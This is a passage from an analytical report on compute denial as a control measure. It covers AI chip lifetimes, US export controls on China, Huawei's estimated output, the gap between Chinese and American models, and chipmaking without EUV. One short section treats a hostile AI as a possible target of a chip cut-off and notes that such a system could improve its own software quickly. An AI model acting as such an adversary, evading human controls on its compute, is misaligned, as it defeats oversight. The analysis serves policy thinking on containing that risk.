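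The ratio stays constant only if the halt covers the adversary's own factories. A war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs would cut off everyone who depends on TSMC, but a state with its own fabs could keep adding chips while other stocks shrank. Suppose a state has 1 million H100e and makes 200,000 more each year. After two years it would have about 1.2 million against everyone else's 12 million, and its ratio would have risen from 6.7% to 9.8%. Under a selective cut-off, in which everyone else keeps adding chips, the same production would leave its ratio at 1.3%. Domestic output that hardly matters in that case could become a serious advantage if production elsewhere stopped.

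### How long do the chips last?

The failure rate becomes important if a cut-off lasts for many years or if the adversary's absolute capacity is what makes it dangerous, but there is little evidence on it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024 and recorded 268 failures related to those chips in 54 days. Epoch AI converts this into one failure per chip about every nine years, or roughly 11% of chips a year, which is close to the tenth in the example. An older study followed 18,688 Nvidia chips in the Titan supercomputer for six years and found one failure per chip every 2.9 years.

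Both figures overstate the loss of chips, because operators can often restart a chip after a failure. Estimates of a chip's average life range from three years to more than nine. There is no good failure data yet for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up most of the compute it sold in 2025. They draw 1,200 to 1,400 watts each, compared with 700 for an H100, so the two may not last equally long. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes exact lifetimes as controversial, but states that many chips from 2023 or earlier are likely still in service.

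The timing of failures matters as much as the average. The example assumes that a tenth of the remaining chips fail every year, regardless of age. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's stock assumes that chips wear out, with an average life of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so a new batch would lose 2% of its chips in the first two years, half by the fifth year and 98% by the eighth.

An adversary that had kept pace with the market before the cut-off would own mostly young chips. If its stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year, 84% of it would be less than two years old. Under the wear-out assumption, it would lose about 12% of its compute in the first two years of the cut-off and about 70% within five. Under the constant-rate assumption, the losses would be 19% and 41%. So a controller that waits for the adversary's chips to fail may see little loss of compute at first, then a rapid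 one. The adversary could delay this loss by running its chips less hard and taking parts from broken machines.

### Old chips that still work

A chip can lose commercial value long before it breaks. Epoch AI cites anecdotal evidence that Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips sold for about half their original price two years after release, a fall of about 30% a year. The chips could still do as much arithmetic as when they were new, but they were worth less because buyers could get something better. When newer chips are scarce, the decline can reverse. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year.

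Data-centre owners with a fixed power supply have good reason to replace chips that still work, because newer chips supply more compute for the same electricity. An A100 draws 400 watts and supplies about 0.32 H100e, so it uses about 2.7 times as much electricity per unit of compute as a Blackwell B200. But an adversary that can't get newer chips gains nothing by switching off its old ones, as long as it can pay for the electricity. Commercial replacement schedules are therefore a poor guide to how long an adversary would keep using its chips.

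Epoch AI's estimates for Ampere, the Nvidia generation that includes the A100, show that a group of chips can lose most of its share of computing power even as its total grows. At the end of 2022, Ampere chips supplied 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips. Two years later they supplied 21%, though their total computing power had risen about 10% because sales had continued for a while and few of the chips had failed. Their share fell almost entirely because Nvidia sold so many H100s. An adversary's share would fall in the same way during the first few years of a cut-off, as others kept buying new chips.

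### What everyone else does with their chips

An adversary whose ratio falls from 6.7% to 1% can still do everything it could do before. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100e is enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and better algorithms would let the adversary get more from the same hardware. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 has the leading AI company using only 6% of its compute, or about 1 million H100e, to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast assumes very fast progress, and that the copies run mostly on chips specialised for inference, which a cut-off adversary might not have. But if the forecast is even roughly right, the example actor's frozen stock would be enough to make the actor extremely dangerous.

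The falling ratio helps only if other people use their growing compute to counter what the adversary does. They might find and fix software vulnerabilities before the adversary can exploit them, watch networks for intrusions, or develop vaccines against an engineered disease. If they use it all for other purposes, such as advertising and office software, the adversary faces no more resistance than it did at the start.

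The model can capture this with one more variable, a, the fraction of everyone else's compute that goes to defence, so that the defenders have a × W(t). If a is 1%, the defenders have 150,000 H100e when the cut-off begins, against the adversary's 1 million. With g at 2.5, they need two years to roughly match it. If a is 10%, they start with 1.5 million and have 9.4 million after two years. Even equal compute may not be enough, since an attacker may need to find only one weakness while the defenders have to fix them all.

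Much of the world's AI compute is not used for this kind of work. The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and by outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's went to choosing posts and ads for its users.

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated enough that a government could raise the share used for defence fairly quickly. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the US government could reach most of the world's AI chips by dealing with five companies, though they would have to take capacity away from paying customers. Raising the share of compute used for defence from 1% to 10% would improve the defenders' position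 tenfold, as much as a perfectly enforced cut-off would achieve in two and a half years.

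## What have the controls on China shown so far?

No government has ever cut an adversary off from new AI chips completely. The United States and its allies have come closest with China, denying it a growing list of machines, chips and components since 2019. These controls have held China's output of AI chips to a small fraction of Nvidia's, but they have not kept Chinese AI models far behind. In December 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best models American companies offered to the public.

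### Seven years of partial denial

China lost access to EUV machines first. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the export licence ASML needs to ship them there. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the telecommunications company that designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which regulates exports, imposed broad controls on 7 October 2022, restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed just inside the limits. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit them.

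Japan and the Netherlands added their own rules on chipmaking equipment in 2023, including limits on ASML's better DUV machines. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) complain that the two countries often adopt new American rules six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese firms time to order years' worth of machines. They also note that ASML could still sell China an older DUV model, the NXT:1980, that is good enough to make 7 nm-class chips.

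The US Bureau of Industry and Security did not announce controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until 2 December 2024, and it gave companies until 31 December to comply fully. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China between those dates, enough for more than 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). At the end of the year it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set the conditions, including that Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many of these chips as it shipped to American users.

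Few H200s were exported to China at first. A senior Commerce official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's own restrictions were partly responsible. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each buyer, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing approved imports case by case and wanted most of the chips to stay outside the mainland. China's small purchases in 2026 therefore don't reliably show how well the American controls worked.

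Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At perhaps $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

### The rules in December 2026

The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and a Chinese company can't get around the ban by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that exporters need a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. The controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment also remain.

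Until November, a Chinese company could still rent abroad the chips it could not buy. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, lists its main parts:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, anywhere in the world.
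- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a Chinese designer's order is not for a restricted AI chip.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the limit is about 760 H100s counted across linked data centres, far too few to train a frontier model. But data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule had probably changed little by December.

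In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to affiliates they own, but it later suspended the change during a trade truce with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

The US government has also weighed enforcement against its relations with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump and Xi Jinping met on the day the new rule took effect but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips (Ng,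 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### How much computing power can Huawei make?

The best estimate of the controls' effect on Chinese production comes from a 2026 Epoch AI study comparing Huawei with Nvidia. Memory limits Huawei's production more than processors do, so Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source, worked out which Ascend chips could use it, and converted the number of chips into H100e.

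| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

An estimated 43% of the computing power Huawei makes in 2026 depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only 14% comes from chips with Chinese HBM. These estimates use Epoch AI's unit counts, its total of 880,000 H100 equivalents, and its finding that Huawei's 950 chip has about half the speed of an H100.

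Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, but their combined computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Using the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei raises the share to 6%. Huawei's real disadvantage is probably larger than these rated speeds suggest, because its software uses the hardware less efficiently.

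The estimate for Chinese HBM is the least certain of those that matter for the future. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, and Epoch AI assumes that published figures for its capacity apply only from the end of each year and that a finished chip appears five months after work on its memory begins. Together, these assumptions cut the estimated output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. Without them, Huawei would make about 360,000 more H100e in 2026, which would raise its output to about 5.4% of Nvidia's, but the conclusion for 2026 would still hold.

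Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies make, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100e. Suppose that China had a tenth of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and got nothing from abroad in 2026. It would end 2026 with 3.1 million out of roughly 52 million, so its share would fall from 10% to 6%. In the selective cut-off model, the share of a country with no production of its own would fall to about 4%, so Chinese factories would make up a third of the loss.

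### Projections to 2030

Huawei will probably run out of stockpiled foreign HBM by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM to reach about 1 million H100e in 2028, when Nvidia may make nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory speed, which matters a great deal for running models, but its output from Chinese HBM would still be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

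The figure of 1 million is a little low for Huawei because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips with ordinary memory. Those chips make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Huawei's published plans include no more of them through 2029, but the plans could change if HBM stays scarce.

In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's capacity for making HBM grows 18-fold in four years, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2028, and Nvidia will presumably have grown by 2030. But it would also equal most of what the whole world had bought by the end of 2025, so the result could satisfy only a controller that cared solely about its lead over China. Epoch AI calls the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and it depends on a chip that Huawei hasn't described yet.

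### A more optimistic account of Chinese factories

Patel and colleagues rate China's ability to make processors more highly. In September 2025, they estimated that SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei was also building its own fabs and had become the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment within two years. They wrote that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

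They still concluded that the controls were working, because China lacked enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its processors. They estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but expected it to make 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They also noticed that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not to allow sales of lithography machines or more access to TSMC. That is good evidence that the HBM controls hurt China most, although governments don't always ask for what they most want.

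The 5 million figure allows a rough estimate of the memory controls' effect. A 910C equals about 0.8 H100e, so without the controls Huawei would have made about 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output for 2026. Its actual output is under 4% of Nvidia's.

Such forecasts can miss changes in chip design. The same report predicted that without smuggling China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025, and it dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei then designed the 950PR to use slower memory. This chip handles the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text, which needs less memory speed than generating the answer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double in 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. Leftover foreign memory accounts for some of the rise, but half of the year's chips use the slower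 memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap in AI capability is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it with an index that combines many tests of AI models. For each open-weight model (one that anyone can download), Raschka looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

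The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap between open and closed models was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. An average over many months is therefore more informative than the gap on any single date. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

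The gap has also narrowed while the controls have been in force. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at nearly ten months in December 2024 and two to three and a half months by mid-2026.

These studies compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon owns far more AI chips than Moonshot could buy. A company's rank depends partly on which models it chooses to release openly. Raschka notes that American companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released. The lag behind those would be longer.

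### Why is the gap so small?

Chinese developers have not had to rely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, one of the slower versions that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek later tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI reports that it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Other Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where firms such as Megaspeed had installed billions of dollars' worth of them, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. So the quality of the Chinese model Kimi is weak evidence of what China could do with only the chips Huawei can make.

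Training a single model also takes a small share of a country's chips. If a frontier model needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chips to train, as Barnett estimates, a country with 2 or 3 million H100e can train several at once. A shortage of chips should first limit how many experiments researchers can run and how many users companies can serve, and the index measures neither. Chinese companies could have a model nearly as good as the best American one but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

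Distillation probably helps too. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer pays only for the queries, while the stronger model's owner has already paid for the computing power needed to find good answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The technique suits post-training, a late stage of development that can greatly improve a model without building a new one from scratch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, is a post-trained version of a model that Moonshot released in July, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). That doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled an American model, and nobody outside these companies can say how much of their progress comes from distillation, because they don't publish their training data.

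If distillation is important, a controller that denies an adversary chips but sells it access to the best models partly undermines its own controls. However, distillation is much better for catching up than for getting ahead, because a developer that overtook everyone else would have no stronger model to learn from.

Chinese companies have also learned to do more with fewer chips. Patel and colleagues mention two methods for running models: processing many requests together, and splitting the stages of each request between different machines. Engineers who are short of chips have a strong reason to find such methods. But American companies can use the same methods once they know about them, so efficiency explains a narrow gap between Chinese and American companies only if the Chinese companies find more of these methods or keep them secret. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish a good deal of their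 work.

Finally, the tests may overstate how capable Chinese models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4–6 months behind on the nine with public questions and 8–10 months behind on the eight with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, more easily than to questions they haven't seen. If the same proportion held in December 2026, a measured gap of three months would really be five or six.

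Kimi's ranking also depends on the index used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that an index from the same testing firm Raschka relied on gave Kimi 55 points in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of every other model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on that index, whereas Raschka's measure put it level with Kimi.

Access to foreign chips is the best documented of these explanations. Because China kept that access and never faced a cut-off, the narrow gap doesn't refute the case for one. But the gap does count against any claim that a large disadvantage in computing power must produce a large disadvantage in the best available model. China had perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its developers stayed within a year of the frontier on every measure above.

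### From China to a company or a hostile AI

China is about the hardest target for chip controls. It has its own foundries and memory makers, a government willing to lose money on them for years, and exports that other countries need. When it restricted shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets in 2025, the American commerce secretary said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to get those shipments restarted. China also had plenty of warning, since the United States announced most of the controls in stages and talked about them long before they took effect.

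A reckless company has none of this, so if the controller stopped its deliveries and rentals, the company could not get another 880,000 H100e from a national foundry. A cut-off should limit a company's hardware far more tightly than the controls have limited China's, unless a state takes the company's side. But a company that already had tens of thousands of chips could use distillation and published methods to keep its models close to the frontier, as Chinese developers have done, and it might need to do so for only a year or two to cause the harm the controller feared.

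The Chinese case is weaker evidence about a hostile AI, against which controls could work better or worse. Such a system would have no fabs of its own at first, and a sudden cut-off would give it no time to stockpile chips. But it could improve its own software much faster than the human engineers at Chinese developers, who are mostly trying to catch up with rivals. The controls have never been tested against such an adversary, so China's record can't be used to estimate how long a fixed stock of chips would hold one back.

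The United States aimed to stay ahead of China, not to keep it below some dangerous amount of computing power. Huawei's output is small only compared with Nvidia's. One year of Huawei's production under the controls, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, provides nearly as much computing power as Meta's frontier AI division was using at the end of 2025.

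## How much can be done with older chipmaking processes?

A chipmaker without EUV machines can still make useful AI chips. SMIC already does so for Huawei, on a process with about half the transistor density of the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei makes up part of the difference by using more silicon and more chips, which takes more electricity and machine time and reduces reliability. Even fabs that stop at 14 nm could in principle make enough chips for a 2024-scale training run, if they could get the memory those chips need.

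### Printing fine lines with a coarser machine

A DUV machine can't print parallel lines less than about 80 nm apart, measured from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. Engineers call this distance the pitch. To get below it, chipmakers use multipatterning, which builds up one layer of the circuit in several passes. Raley, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes*, tested a common method that halves the pitch to 40 nm:

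1. The machine prints lines 80 nm apart, and an etching step turns them into a row of temporary ridges.
2. A second machine coats the ridges with a thin, even film.
3. Another etching step removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on both sides of each ridge.
4. A further step removes the ridges. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so there are now twice as many lines.
5. The walls serve as a mask for etching the finer pattern into the layer below.

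Repeating the coating and etching on the new walls gives four lines for every printed one. Raley and colleagues used this quadruple patterning to reduce the pitch from 120 nm to 30 nm.

The walls form unbroken lines, but a circuit needs lines with gaps, so the chipmaker has to use extra masks to cut them. Raley and colleagues count three DUV exposures for a fine metal layer, one for the lines and two for the cuts, compared with one EUV exposure. More complicated patterns need more DUV exposures. According to SemiWiki, Chinese groups have considered using six masks for one layer of a 5 nm chip.

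The extra passes needed without EUV make each wafer take longer to finish. ASML, which sells EUV machines, counted 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip with DUV and 9 with EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices*. An average fab needs 1 to 1.5 days for each mask layer (*Battling Fab Cycle Times*, from the same publication), so 25 more steps would add about four or five weeks. This delay doesn't necessarily reduce a fab's output, because thousands of wafers are in progress at once. But each pass also uses machine time, which is limited if an adversary can't buy more lithography machines. If each wafer needs twice as many passes, the same machines can process only half as many wafers.

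Alignment also gets harder, because each cut has to land on a pattern already on the wafer, and one that lands a few nanometres off can sever the wrong line. If the ridges come out slightly too wide, the gaps between the final lines alternate between wide and narrow. Small losses multiply across steps, so if each of 25 extra steps ruined 1% of the dies, only 78% would survive (0.99²⁵).

SMIC's newest process, N+3, relies heavily on these methods. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor and measured its wires under an electron microscope. The finest wires had a pitch of 32.5 nm, which requires quadruple patterning. The matching wires on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, have a pitch of about 40 nm and need only double patterning. N+3 fits slightly more transistors into each square millimetre than N6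 does, but it is a more difficult and expensive process.

### Why large dies suffer most

Epoch AI supposes that 70% of the dies for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor work. By the formula for random defects, e^(−D × A), that implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and the same defect rate gives much lower yields for AI chips:

| Die | Area | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% |
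| One of two dies in an Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| One of two dies in an Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 mm² | 12% |

These figures are too low for chips with spare circuits, but they explain Huawei's choice of smaller dies for the 950. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. On SMIC's lines, shrinking the die from 665 to 400 mm² would roughly double the share of silicon that ends up in working dies. Patel and colleagues also cite poor yields on large dies as a reason SMIC gave most of its advanced capacity to phone processors.

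Nobody outside SMIC knows its yields. In early 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* reported claims that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC and that its 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If the higher price applied to whole wafers, a working chip cost at least four times as much as TSMC's. But engineers quoted by Asia Times guessed that SMIC's 7 nm yield might be 50%, which conflicts with the earlier claim because a third of TSMC's yield can't exceed 33%. The sources may have had different chips in mind, and SMIC has had more than two years of practice since then.

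### Half the density

SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold lead in density through 2030.

SMIC can still improve without EUV. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that its next process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimeter, about the density of TSMC's N5 from 2020, and the one after that 164 million. The first would probably require quadruple patterning on more layers, and the second would require moving power wiring to the back of the wafer. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* suggests that multipatterning might take SMIC to 3 nm if China ignored the losses. That is possible for a small number of chips, but an adversary with a fixed set of machines would make fewer wafers with each improvement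 in density.

Older transistors also need more energy for the same work. Apple's M1 processor, made by TSMC at 5 nm in 2020, is 57% faster at integer arithmetic than the best core in Huawei's new phone chip at about the same power. Apple's better design accounts for some of that difference.

### Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 petaflops (13.5 million billion operations a second) in FP4, a 4-bit number format used mainly for running models. Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 2. Matching the peak arithmetic of 100,000 B300s would therefore take 675,000 Ascend 950s, or 45% of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. That total includes 430,000 of the older 910C, so the share of the 950s alone is 63%. The 100,000 B300s are less than 2% of Nvidia's output.

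The gap is much smaller in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. A B300 reads 8 terabytes a second and an Ascend 950DT reads 4, so 200,000 950DTs would match 100,000 B300s. Bandwidth matters most while a model is generating its answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, 100,000 B300s would cost $4 billion, as would enough 950DTs to match their bandwidth. Buying enough 950DTs to match their arithmetic speed would cost $13.5 billion.

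Huawei can't make full use of this advantage yet. The 950DT needs scarce HBM, and Huawei will make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026. The more common 950PR reads just 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 22 for Nvidia's Rubin.

Whether the Ascends need more electricity than the B300s also depends on the measure used to match them. A B300 draws up to about 1,400 watts, so 100,000 draw up to about 140 megawatts before cooling. The 675,000 Ascends would draw more than that if each used over 207 watts, and Epoch AI puts an Ascend's power in the hundreds of watts. At 500 watts each, for example, they would draw 338 megawatts, 2.4 times as much. At the same wattage, the 200,000 Ascends that match the B300s in bandwidth would draw 100 megawatts.

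Transistor density explains little of the gap in arithmetic performance. TSMC makes the B300 on its 5 nm family of processes, which is about 1.2 times as dense as N+3. The B300 also has roughly twice the area of processor silicon. Together these account for a factor of about 2.4. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from differences in design, clock speed and power, and a better design could close some of it without new lithography machines. Nvidia's Rubin will use a denser 3 nm process, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027.

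### More silicon in each package

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations, for a fourfold gain by the end of 2028. SMIC's next process would increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

Adding dies to a package makes assembly more likely to fail and each failure more expensive. Suppose a package has ten parts and attaching each one succeeds 99% of the time. Then about 90% of packages work. With twenty parts, about 82% do. Each failure can waste good processor dies and HBM, the component whose loss would hurt Huawei most. More silicon in a package also means more heat to remove.

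TSMC is enlarging its packages too. Its packages in 2026 can hold 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die, and it plans to reach 14 times by 2028. Huawei can make a better chip with larger packages, but it probably won't catch up with Nvidia.

### More chips in each system

IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that the speed of a single chip has limited strategic importance where buyers can network many chips. Huawei's strategy depends on such networking. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in one rack. Huawei plans to ship a system with 8,192 Ascend 950s at the end of 2026. On paper, it would deliver 16.4 exaflops, as much as 17 Nvidia racks with 72 B300s each, but its chips will fill 128 racks.

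The main drawback is slower communication between chips. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed, 0.9 terabytes a second each. CloudMatrix also lets all its 384 chips communicate at full speed, but at 0.4 terabytes a second each. With 8,192 chips, Huawei has to use a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Neighbouring chips have fast links, but data for a distant chip passes through shared connections that may be congested. Huawei advertises about 1 terabyte a second for each chip, but that is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach its destination much more slowly.

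Some work suits a system of many linked chips. Many large models are divided into "experts", and each piece of text goes to only a few of them. Engineers can spread the experts over many chips, which exchange very small messages. Google's experience is also encouraging for Huawei, since Google connects up to 9,216 of its TPUv7 chips in one system, though its network is different from Huawei's and its software is more mature.

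Software could matter almost as much as the chips, so Huawei could gain a lot from improving its software. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

Large systems also fail more often. Meta's H100s had about one failure per chip every nine years. At that rate, a set of 100,000 chips has a failure every 47 minutes, and a set of 675,000 has one every seven minutes. A single failure can halt a training run in which all the chips work in step, so the operator needs spare chips and has to save the run's progress often. Huawei's long optical connections add parts that can fail, and they use more power than the short copper cables inside an Nvidia rack.

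### Stacking one die on another

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which splits a block of circuitry between two dies and bonds them face to face through dense copper contacts. Some signals then travel a short vertical distance instead of a long path across the die. Huawei reports that its first phone chip built this way, from 2026, has 54% more transistors for its footprint, uses 41% less power and runs at a 13% higher peak speed. The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030.

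Folding saves space but not silicon, because a two-layer chip takes twice as much processed wafer as a single-layer chip with the same footprint. It can also greatly reduce yield. If a manufacturer bonds two whole wafers, a good die may land on a bad one, so the yield of the stack is the product of the two layers' yields. At the defect rate assumed above, 49% of phone-sized stacks would work, but only 12% of stacks the size of an Ascend 950 die. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of this loss, but the manufacturer would have to place each die separately with great precision.

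Heat is another problem with stacking chips. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and stacking puts one hot layer on top of another.

Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, but it counts the transistors in every layer above a given area. STEEL Team and colleagues convert that target to 295 million transistors per square millimetre on their own measure of density. An AMD chip due in 2026 would reach 460 million on the same measure if its stacked layers were also counted. Nvidia is expected to stack two layers of a 1.6 nm-class process in 2028, two years before Huawei's first folded AI chip.

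Export controls currently do little to stop this plan. Epoch AI finds that they don't cover most die-bonding tools. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies to wafers, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

### What older processes cost

The best-known early estimate of the cost of older nodes comes from *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Khan and Mann concluded that using older AI chips would make AI work at least ten times as expensive and slow, mainly because old transistors use so much electricity. A companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), set the cutoff for older chips at 16 nm and calculated costs over a chip's three-year life.

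Manufacturing cost was a much smaller part of the problem. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces Khan and Mann's price estimates for a large chip with the same number of transistors at each node. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how the same circuit's area and power change across nodes, relative to 12 nm.

| Node | Price per wafer, 2020 | Price per chip, 2020 | Relative area | Relative power |
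|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 3 nm | not available | not available | 0.14 | 0.43 |

At 16/12 nm the chip cost only 39% more than at 5 nm, because cheaper wafers offset most of the cost of the extra area.

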